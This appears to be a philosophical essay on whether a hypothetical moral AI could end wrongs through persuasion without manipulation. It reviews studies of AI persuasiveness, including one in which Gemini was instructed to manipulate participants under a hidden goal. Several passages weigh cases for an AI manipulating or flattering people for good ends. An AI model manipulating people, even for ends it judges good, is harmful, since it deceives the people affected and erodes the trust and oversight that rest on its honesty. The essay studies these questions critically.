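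Vegetarians had taught all the meat classes in that study. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated it with both vegetarian and meat-eating teachers. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and it rose even among students whose teachers said they ate meat. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, though only 113 students supplied receipts. Showing a film with footage from factory farms made no detectable difference to opinion.

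Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020) taught economics students about the effects of meat on climate and health. The share of their campus meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned almost to its old level by the end of the year. But when Jalil and colleagues (2023) analysed three years of meals, they estimated a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. This is the best evidence that a single lesson can produce a lasting change in conduct, although most of the students' meals still contained meat.

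### From conviction to conduct

Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it about as often. Students' stated plans also predicted their purchases poorly. In the 2020 study, the correlation between planning to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food and buying meat was −0.22, so plans accounted for about 5% of the variation in purchases.

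Persuasion can fail when someone would lose too much by giving up a wrongful practice. An argument may double the pull of her conscience, *m*, from 3 to 6, but she will still carry on if her gain from the practice, *g*, is 10.

Persuasion therefore works better alongside a substitute. Suppose 100 people have values of *g* spread evenly from 0 to 10, and everyone's *m* is 2. Then 20 people abstain. If an argument raises *m* to 3, ten more abstain. Now suppose a substitute first halves everyone's *g*, so the values run from 0 to 5. With *m* at 2, 40 people abstain, and the same argument persuades another 20, because more people are now close enough to stopping for it to change what they do.

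Habit is another reason that changing people's minds may not change what they do. Wendy Wood and colleagues (2002) had students record what they were doing every hour, and more than a third of their actions were things they did almost daily in the same place. Someone who buys the same ham sandwich every day may not think about pigs when she orders it, even if she is strongly convinced that pig farming is wrong. Even when people intend to change, they often fall short. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

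Sometimes a person thinks about a choice, judges that she should refuse, and gives in anyway. Aristotle called this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Some philosophers doubt that it happens quite like this. R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that anyone who sincerely accepts that she ought to do something will do it if she is physically and psychologically able to. On his view, a professor who condemns eating meat but still eats it either doesn't fully mean what he says or can't stop himself.

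The disagreement affects what a moral AI should do next. If the professor is only half convinced, a better argument might be enough. If he is fully convinced but weak-willed, he needs practical help, such as a good vegetarian lunch close to his office. The AI could also help him plan ahead. In the petition experiments, asking people to plan when, where and how they would sign raised signing by 21.2 points, five more than giving them facts did. But they could sign within minutes, while someone giving up meat has to stick to the plan for many meals.

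Weakness of will matters less when one decision is enough to end the wrong. Once an AI has persuaded a slaveholder that slavery is wrong, it could suggest that he immediately sign a deed freeing the people he enslaves, before he has time to think about his debts. It would have to be careful, because rushing people into irreversible acts is a common way to take advantage of them.

### Better persuaders and unwilling listeners

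None of these experiments shows the limit of how persuasive a far more capable AI could be. People can read only so fast, so a better AI would gain little by writing even more. But it might work out which consideration a particular person has overlooked, or earn her trust over several years. In the experiments, strangers talked for a few minutes about issues the researchers had assigned. The researchers also asked for very little, at most a few pounds or a signature, so the results are a poor guide to whether argument could persuade someone to give up most of his wealth.

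A moral AI that was open about its methods would also have to say that it was an AI, which the systems tested against human experts did not do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but people might react differently to an AI that was trying to change how they lived.

A greater difficulty is that the people in these studies had agreed to take part, usually for pay, or were students whose course included the lesson. Many wrongdoers would not agree to listen. In 1835 a crowd in Charleston, South Carolina, took abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them. If nine slaveholders in ten refused to listen, even an argument that convinced everyone who heard it would leave most enslaved people enslaved.

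Forcing people to listen would be coercion, but the AI could try to reach those who refused through people they already trusted. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and a slaveholder who burned a pamphlet might still listen to his brother. The AI would first have to persuade the brother, who might own slaves himself.

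## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A moral AI that tried to reach a slaveholder through his brother could help the brother give good reasons, or it could coach him to shame or lie to the slaveholder. None of these methods involves a threat, but premise 4 of the optimistic argument also requires the AI's gentle means to be permissible. The usual objection to shaming and lying is that they are manipulative. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is.

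### Five accounts of manipulation

On one view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal message that makes cinema-goers buy cola without knowing they have seen the message. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that ordinary manipulation is rarely like that. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. Broadening the account to cover every non-rational influence would include too much, because a job applicant who wears a smart suit would then be manipulating the interviewer.

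The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to put people into faulty mental states. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who convinces Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him. It fits nagging less well, because parents whose son asks for a new phone forty times may buy it without acquiring any false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle's more recent answer is that such pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. But it isn't obviously a mistake for parents to decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

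On Noggle's account, a moral AI could influence people in many ways without manipulating them. Guilt is an appropriate response to owning slaves, so making a slaveholder feel guilty would not be manipulation unless he came to feel worse than he should.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions, and the target is not aware of this and could not easily become aware of it. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is a plausible example, because customers don't notice that the arrangement affects what they choose.

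However, some manipulation is easy to see. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from Moti Gorin in which a worker who wants a promotion openly tempts his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink. She knows what he is doing but relapses and loses the promotion. Klenk also objects that whether someone has manipulated you should not depend on whether you noticed. Susser and colleagues suspect that apparently open manipulators have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but Gorin's worker was not trying to hide anything.

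Klenk thinks the mark of manipulation is indifference. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for it. One of his best examples is a system that recommends whatever videos keep people watching, regardless of whether they have any reason to watch. Unlike accounts that require a scheming manipulator, this one can apply to software that has no intentions.

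Klenk's account may be too broad, though. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) counts a politician as manipulative if she gives voters sound arguments only because she expects sound arguments to win. That label is hard to accept, since the voters got what they needed to make up their own minds. The account also covers parents who get a toddler to bed by singing instead of explaining why sleep matters. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong, and he allows that coercion may be a form of it.

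Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), a patient doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. Pressure doesn't explain all manipulation, because Iago can manipulate Othello by deceiving him, without putting any pressure on him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works this way.

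The variety has led some philosophers to combine the accounts or give up on a definition. Joel Rudinow (1978) counted an influence as manipulative if it used deception or a supposed weakness in the target. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that no set of conditions can define manipulation, and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clear cases.

### The same cases on each account

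Suppose a moral AI does each of the following:

- **Photograph.** It shows a man who often drives drunk a real photograph of a fatal crash, which frightens him.
- **Misleading fact.** It tells a diner that a man who ate beef every day died at 40. This is true, but a lorry hit him.
- **Default.** It gets a canteen to serve the vegetarian dish to everyone who doesn't ask for meat, without saying why.
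- **Exhausted listener.** It waits until a woman has worked a double shift before giving her a sound argument, because she will be too tired to think of objections.
- **Flattery.** It praises a slaveholder for a sense of justice he has never shown, then gives him a good argument for freeing the people he enslaves.

The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation. In the "bypasses reason" column, emotions that fit the facts count as part of reasoning.

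| Case | Bypasses reason | Faulty mental state | Hidden influence | Indifference | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | No | No, if his fear fits the risk | No | Only if the AI didn't care whether it showed him the danger | No |
| Misleading fact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Default | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless the canteen announces it | Yes | No |
| Exhausted listener | Partly | Perhaps | Yes, if she doesn't know why the AI waited | Yes | Only if the AI won't let her go to bed |
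| Flattery | Partly | Yes | Yes, unless he sees through it | Yes | No |

The misleading fact is the clearest case of manipulation, yet it doesn't bypass the diner's reason. He reasons sensibly from what the AI told him and reaches a false conclusion about beef. A definition of manipulation therefore has to include corrupting someone's reasoning as well as bypassing it.

In the flattery case, the sound conclusion does not excuse the method. The slaveholder ought to free the people he enslaves, but he may do it because he enjoys the praise. The tired woman's conclusion is also correct, but she had no fair chance to test the argument. If she thinks of an objection the next morning, she may reasonably feel that the AI took advantage of her.

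The default is harder to judge, because every menu has to be arranged somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that an arrangement can still be manipulative, using the example of a crowded train on which passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another. A man who deliberately bumps a rival off the train to make the rival late for a job interview cannot excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

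Defaults can also strongly influence what people choose. In three Danish experiments by Pelle Hansen and colleagues (2021), making the vegetarian lunch the default at conferences raised the share who chose it from at most 12.5% to more than 85%. But a default may not need secrecy to work. When George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people about their preferences for end-of-life care, a default answer still influenced them after they had been told about it. A canteen could probably put up a sign explaining its default and keep much of the effect.

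The AI can therefore avoid most of the disputed cases without settling the definition of manipulation. It could use a typical photograph and say how common such crashes are, explain how the beef eater died, put up the sign, wait until morning, and leave out the false praise. It is uncertain how much persuasive power the AI would lose by doing so.

### How often AI manipulates and how far it moves people

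In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In their view, manipulation always does some harm, which they call process harm, even if the target is not influenced. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person with a belief or decision that is bad for them.

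They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants gave their opinion on a public policy. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Cards:** they read one-sided information on cards.
- **Hidden goal:** they exchanged at least five rounds of messages with an AI system, Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side without deceiving anyone or inventing facts.
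- **Hidden goal plus manipulation:** they did the same, but the AI's instructions also told it to use particular manipulative techniques.

Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The researchers used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including exaggerated fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and blaming an outside group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. These rates are approximate because the checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a harder set.

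The next table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side had switched by the end. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, manipulative techniques were more than three times as common in one AI condition as in the other, but the small difference in switching could easily be due to chance. Conversations that used fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to change them more. These are only correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons. For example, the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting.

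Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how far it moves people. Their evidence comes from public policy, the only one of the three subjects in which they counted manipulative techniques. In health, instructing the model to manipulate raised switching from 41% to 55%, a statistically significant difference. Manipulation may have caused the increase, but participants also rated this version of the AI as more knowledgeable and engaging on average.

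Participants in India often responded differently from those in the other two countries, so the results may not hold elsewhere. No participant talked to an AI that was open about what it wanted, so the study cannot show how persuasive an honest AI would be. Still, the policy result is mildly encouraging for a moral AI, because a model that used far fewer manipulative techniques was about as persuasive.

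### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law bans a narrower range of conduct. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

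Under DeepMind's definition, the AI harms the diner by misleading him about beef, whatever he orders. Article 5 would probably allow the same trick, because losing a beef lunch isn't significant harm. Requiring significant harm makes sense in a law, since regulators can't investigate every misleading remark. But DeepMind's researchers want to test a model before its release, when they can observe how it behaves but not what damage it will do.

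Article 5 would be a poor guide for a moral AI, because much of the manipulation such an AI might consider would do nobody significant harm. The rule could also protect wrongdoers. If the AI tricked a slaveholder into freeing people, he might lose most of his wealth, and a court could regard that as significant harm.

### Manipulating people for a good end

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would approve, because the trick saves many lives.

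Similarly, suppose the AI's flattery leads a slaveholder to free 50 people. Nobody uses force, and he loses only a power he had no right to. If it would be permissible to free them by force, it is hard to see why a few insincere compliments would be worse.

Even if the flattery is justified, it may still be wrong in some way. If so, the AI should use an honest argument whenever one would work as well. This is more plausible than the view that manipulation is not wrong at all in such cases, which would give the AI no reason to prefer honesty. If the interrogator could learn where the bomb was simply by asking, it would be strange for him to think that nothing counted against tricking the prisoner.

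One view is that manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers". Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons as a means to their own ends, even when they are trying to help her. Sarah Buss is less troubled, because manipulated people still make their own choices, and she thinks some manipulation is a valuable part of ordinary life, including romance.

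Sophie Gibert goes further. She thinks manipulation is never wrong in itself, and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. It is hard to name a right that the AI would infringe by flattering a slaveholder, so on her view the flattery may not wrong him. The objection that manipulation is disrespectful is stronger when the target has a better claim to an honest explanation. The diner, for example, is doing something that many thoughtful people consider innocent, and a secret campaign aimed at the whole public would also manipulate people who had done nothing wrong.

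Lost trust is a more practical objection to manipulation. Suppose the AI frees 1,000 people a year by honest persuasion, and flattering one slaveholder would free 50 more. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance people will find out, and that if they do, half of those who now listen to the AI will stop, so it will free 500 fewer people a year. The expected loss is 50 people in the first year, which cancels the gain. If the distrust lasts for five years, the expected loss is 250. The AI would also need people to believe its safety studies and promises, so the damage could spread well beyond persuasion.

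An AI that was certain nobody would find out could ignore this calculation. But people would know that a far more capable AI could probably hide its manipulation, so they would trust it only if it was known for refusing to manipulate people even when it could get away with it.

Manipulation also removes a check on error. A moral AI knows what is morally right but may not know every relevant fact. It might wrongly believe that a farming family could easily live on another crop. If it openly explains its reasons, the family can tell it that the crop fails in their soil. Manipulating them into switching could hide that reasoning from the people most likely to notice the mistake.

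### Comparison with open coercion

Suppose the AI wants to end drunk driving in a town. It could help the council introduce an extra £50 fine, or it could secretly fill drivers' news with stories about crashes until they became too anxious to drink before driving. The fine seems better, even though it is coercive and the news campaign is not.

A driver fined for drunk driving knows who imposed the fine and why. She can appeal, campaign to repeal it, or stop driving drunk. A driver whose news the AI has secretly selected doesn't know there is anything to object to. Susser and colleagues call coercion "forthright" because people usually know when it is happening. Its victims are angry about the limits placed on them, whereas people who discover they were manipulated feel played.

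This is a problem for the optimistic argument. If the news campaign were the only non-coercive way to end drunk driving in time, premise 3 would be true in this case because an effective non-coercive means would exist. But premise 4 would be false because the campaign would be impermissible. The AI would then have to choose between imposing a mild fine and letting people keep driving drunk, and the fine would be easy to defend.

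Openness is less valuable when nobody can do anything about what they see. A driver can contest a council's fine because a court can overrule the council. If a far more capable AI imposed the fine, an appeal would matter only if the AI had agreed to obey the ruling.

Manipulation is sometimes better than open coercion. Suppose a man with a knife asks the AI where his wife is hiding. Lying to him would be better than breaking his arm, and much better than telling him the truth. The lie affects one man when he is about to do something terrible, and once his wife is safe, the AI can tell everyone what it did. It could not disclose the news campaign in this way if drivers would stop being anxious once they knew how the AI had chosen their stories.

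## Persuasion by a far better reasoner

Even if the AI gives up lies, flattery and secret news campaigns, and tells people only true things that bear on the question, a listener may be unable to judge the argument that persuades her. A chess grandmaster could use only true statements to convince a beginner that a losing move is brilliant, by pointing out the threats it creates and leaving out the reply that refutes it. The beginner would feel that she understood the position.

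The same trick can work on moral questions. Suppose 60 facts are relevant to a question, 30 on each side, and there is time to discuss only 20. A skilled persuader could argue for either side using only true statements, and a listener who doesn't know what the persuader left out might think the matter settled.

### Does the method depend on truth?

In a 2017 essay, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", the blogger Scott Alexander suggested testing whether a weapon favors the side that is right. *Asymmetric Weapons* (Ravid, 2021) explains that Alexander called violence a symmetric weapon because a punch hits just as hard whoever is in the right. He called logical debate asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence. He classed rhetoric with violence because it worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. People who rely on symmetric weapons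 can at best hope "to win by coincidence".

Alexander was answering Nathan Robinson, who had argued in *"Debate" Versus Persuasion* (Current Affairs, 2017) that debate is a contest of persuasion and that rhetoric does not deserve its bad reputation. Robinson has a point, because a vivid story can make someone notice a fact she had ignored, but she should still ask whether an equally vivid story would have convinced her of something false.

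Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the test precise. Let *a* be the chance that a persuader convinces her of a claim if it is true, and *b* the chance if it is false. If she starts at even odds and the persuader convinces her, the probability that the claim is true is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

| Success with truths (*a*) | Success with falsehoods (*b*) | Probability that the claim is true |
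|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 52% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 40% | 5% | 89% |
| 99% | 98% | 50% |

The strength of the evidence a listener gets from being convinced depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. The clumsy persuader in the third row fails most of the time, but the listeners he convinces have as much reason for confidence as those convinced by the persuader in the second row. The persuader in the last row almost always succeeds, so being convinced by it is almost no evidence that its claim is true.

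Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured rates of persuasion in an experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a two-choice quiz while a human or an AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued by text for one of the answers. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers rewarded human persuaders for persuading people and quiz takers for answering correctly.

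Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Quiz takers agreed with Claude more often, but if persuaders argue for right and wrong answers equally often, agreeing with Claude gives a 66% chance of being right, compared with 71% for agreeing with a human.

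In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for it or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. An ordinary version of GPT-4o, free to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one. In an earlier experiment with the safeguards removed, the averages were also close, but very large changes were more often towards the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points against a theory and only 7% moving that far towards one.

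When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief in the theories it argued against by 11 points, but raised belief in those it argued for by only 4.6. Requiring accuracy therefore clearly favored the truth. But belief in mostly false theories still rose, and only about 6% of the claims the AI made for them were clearly false. Most of the persuasion must have come from misleading statements that were true or roughly true.

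A moral AI would never argue for a moral claim it knew to be false, so everyone it convinced would be right. But a listener can't tell a moral AI from a skilled fraud just by hearing it argue, so the argument alone doesn't justify her in believing it. If she knows the AI is honest, that gives her an excellent reason to believe it, and the argument adds little.

### What makes AI more persuasive and less accurate

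The most detailed evidence on how AI persuades comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 AI models, from one small enough for a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in early 2025. As in the comparison with human experts, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which here lasted about nine minutes.

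Conversations with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. The researchers then varied how they built and instructed the models. They checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals.

| Technique | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
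| A second model picks the most persuasive draft of each reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | +1.6 | Positive where later training was the same |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 | – |
| Further training on successful conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

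The figures in the second and last rows come from models whose developers let others retrain them. Picking the best draft helped the leading commercial models much less.

The techniques that worked did so mostly by getting the AI to make more claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling them to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the best techniques would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

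An honest AI might still be a strong persuader. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones did not predict persuasion. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of saying so much, and an AI that could produce 22 true claims as quickly would probably do just as well. Among models with the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasiveness does not always reduce accuracy.

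If people respond to the number of claims they hear, and false claims persuade them about as well as true ones, they are not doing much checking. Twenty-two claims in nine minutes is about one every 25 seconds. An honest AI would not make false claims, but it would not make its listeners any better at spotting a misleading selection of true ones.

### Fair terms for the listener

A listener can also ask whether the persuader is treating her fairly. One test is whether the method would still work after the AI explained it. If the AI admitted picking 20 facts from 60 because they favoured its side, she would ask to hear the other 40. The explanation has to be specific, though. Liu and colleagues warned their quiz takers that the person or AI advising them might not be helpful, and many still followed bad advice.

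It also matters whether she can reply and consult others. Replying only to the AI doesn't help her much, because a far better reasoner will have a response to everything she says. She needs time to think the argument over and talk to people who know her circumstances.

An AI trying to persuade someone should also give her the reasons against its view. But it could present a weak version of the opposing case without saying anything false, so people who hold the opposing view should write that case themselves.

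Finally, she should have agreed to the conversation. Marshall thinks, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, that fully informed, rational consent can make even underhand rhetorical tricks permissible. Few people could give such consent to a far more capable AI, because they would not know how likely it was to change their minds. The AI could help by publishing how often it changes people's minds. Someone who knew that 700 of the last 1,000 people like her had changed their opinion after talking to it would better understand what she was agreeing to.

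A conversation can meet all these conditions and still fail the truth test. If the argument is 300 difficult pages long, she may read it willingly, hear the objections, and consult her friends. She may still be no more likely to accept a sound version than a subtly flawed one.

### Being persuaded and taking someone's word

Someone who cannot follow an AI's argument might defer to it, accepting the conclusion simply because the AI says so. Someone who has been persuaded can explain the reasons to a friend and say what would count against them. She would also keep her belief if she learned that the AI had only been playing devil's advocate, whereas someone who had deferred would no longer have a reason to hold it.

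Deference is often sensible. Most patients can't check their doctor's reasoning, but they know that doctors are right fairly often, that other doctors would object to bad advice, and that their own doctor gains little by misleading them. A moral AI could build a similar record on factual matters, for example by predicting which crops would fail. Building one on moral questions is much harder, because people disagree about which answers to count as correct.

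Some philosophers think moral deference is defective even when the adviser is reliable. In an example from Alison Hills (2009), Eleanor likes meat but believes eating it is wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but Hills argues that she doesn't understand why. She would therefore struggle to apply the lesson to a new case, such as eating oysters.

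David Enoch (2014) replies that a person who defers to a more reliable judge is less likely to wrong somebody, and that avoiding wrongs to others matters more than working out the answer oneself. That seems right when victims would suffer while the person worked it out. A slaveholder who frees people because he trusts the AI has done what they needed, and he can try to understand later why slavery is wrong.

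Enoch's argument depends on knowing who is more reliable. Suppose a woman judges a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. A real moral AI would be right 99% of the time, allowing for factual mistakes, but an impostor would be right only 20% of the time. If *t* is the probability that the AI is genuine, deferring is better when

0.99*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*) > 0.6,

which means when *t* is more than about 51%. The stakes matter as well. Skipping meat for a month on the word of a doubtful adviser costs little if the adviser is wrong, so she could do that even if *t* were lower. Giving up her farm would call for a great deal more confidence.

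### When honest argument intrudes

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that rational persuasion can be paternalistic when the persuader doubts someone's ability to recognise or weigh reasons about her own good, conveys that doubt by offering the reasons, and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make. Philosophers often assume that rational persuasion can't be paternalistic, since it leaves people to make up their own minds.

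Suppose a woman has to decide whether to care for her ill father at home. Before she has begun to think about it, the AI sends her a complete list of considerations in order of importance. The list may be flawless, but she could reasonably infer that the AI didn't expect her to manage without it. She has also lost the chance to work the question out for herself.

The AI's low opinion of a person's reasoning might be accurate, but that would not entitle it to interfere. In an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina takes over part of Ursula's decision about where to study because she considers herself the better judge. Ursula may agree that Tina is better at choosing courses and still resent the interference, because Tina's skill gives her no right to guide Ursula's choice.

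Critics of Tsai dispute his account of what makes rational persuasion objectionable. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that offering reasons can be objectionable, but only because it goes against the listener's will. On that view, the AI need only ask before it argues, whereas on Tsai's view someone who asked for help could still feel insulted by how the AI gave it. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of their own understanding, and that such interference is sometimes justified.

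Tsai's argument concerns a person's own good, so it has less force when other people are the victims. A slaveholder can't complain that slavery is his private business. The AI might still insult him by assuming he is too stupid to see the point, but keeping quiet because of that assumption would be no more respectful.

Marshall's argument applies to a wider range of cases. He thinks people hold many political beliefs partly for personal reasons, such as fitting in with their families, but take pride in having reasoned their way to them. Suppose a livestock farmer believes that his work is honourable, and giving up this belief would estrange him from his father. If the AI discusses only the evidence, it is insensitive to what he might lose. If it says openly that he believes this for his father's sake, it insults his reasoning. If it quietly works on his feelings about his father, it manipulates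 him.

Marshall thinks political persuasion is often justified but can leave the persuader with something to apologise for. Ending a grave wrong matters much more than that, though the AI could leave itself less to apologise for by asking the farmer whether he wanted to talk about his father.

### One speaker addressing everyone

A person who argues with a neighbour can later hear a different opinion from a friend. If a single AI advises everybody, her friends may only repeat what it told them. If ten of them agreed with her, she would count that as ten pieces of evidence, even though all ten opinions came from the AI.

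A group can also become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If everyone instead adopts the view of an adviser that is right 95% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, but the majority's falls from about 98% to 95%, because everyone is wrong whenever the adviser is.

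That example makes human judgement look better than it is, because people's moral errors are rarely independent. Whole societies accepted slavery, and consulting more people who had grown up with it would not have corrected the mistake. A moral AI could correct a shared error of that kind. But if it were everyone's only adviser, people would share its errors too, and one factual mistake about a new crop could ruin every farm in a region in the same year.

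An unwanted argument would also be harder to escape when it came from an AI present in every phone and classroom than when it came from a friend who keeps talking about diet. People would need a reliable way to tell the AI to drop a subject, except perhaps when they were about to harm somebody.

### Slower arguments, rivals, publication and questions

A simple remedy is for the AI to say less. In the later comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI held to human speed and length lost its lead over coached debaters. Whether such a limit helps the listener depends on which successes it removes. If the limit cuts *a* from 80% to 60% and *b* from 75% to 30%, being persuaded raises the probability that the claim is true to 67% instead of 52%. If *b* falls only to 56%, she is no better off, and the AI is less useful. Nobody has measured which would happen.

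Rival advisers attack *b* more directly, because each has a reason to expose the other's false claims and omissions. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI systems argue for different answers to questions about stories, then had people who had not read the stories answer the questions. These people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the arguments. The debaters could quote the stories, which contained the answers. Moral disputes often lack such a text, and a moral AI might have no equal to argue against.

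Costello and colleagues also had a second AI argue against the first. After an AI with its safeguards removed had argued for a conspiracy theory, a conversation with the second AI lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the researchers had also told people that the first AI had misled them, so the experiment can't show whether people recognised the better argument or believed whichever AI spoke last.

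Publishing arguments lets critics examine them without a deadline. If each reader has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw, 300 readers working independently have a 95% chance that at least one will. That reader can then warn the others. A private argument written for a single listener gets no such scrutiny. Tailoring added only 0.4 points in the 2025 study, so the AI would lose little persuasive power by giving it up. It would lose more by giving up conversation, but it could publish its main arguments and then discuss them with anyone who asked.

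Asking questions instead of stating conclusions makes it easier for a listener to reach a view through her own reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories just by getting people to reflect on their uncertainty. But questions can steer people as firmly as statements. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates claims that he is only asking an enslaved boy questions about geometry, yet many of the questions contain the answer, and the boy only has to agree. To avoid this, the AI would have to ask questions that it was willing to hear answered either way, and let the listener ask questions too.

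Publishing the AI's arguments for independent critics to examine is probably the best of these remedies, because it helps even people who can't follow the arguments themselves. They can see whether anyone has found a serious flaw, much as patients rely on other doctors to catch bad advice. This review takes time, which victims may not have, but the arguments against some of the worst wrongs are short. A slaveholder, for example, doesn't need a superhuman reasoner or a panel of critics to understand that the people he owns want to be free.
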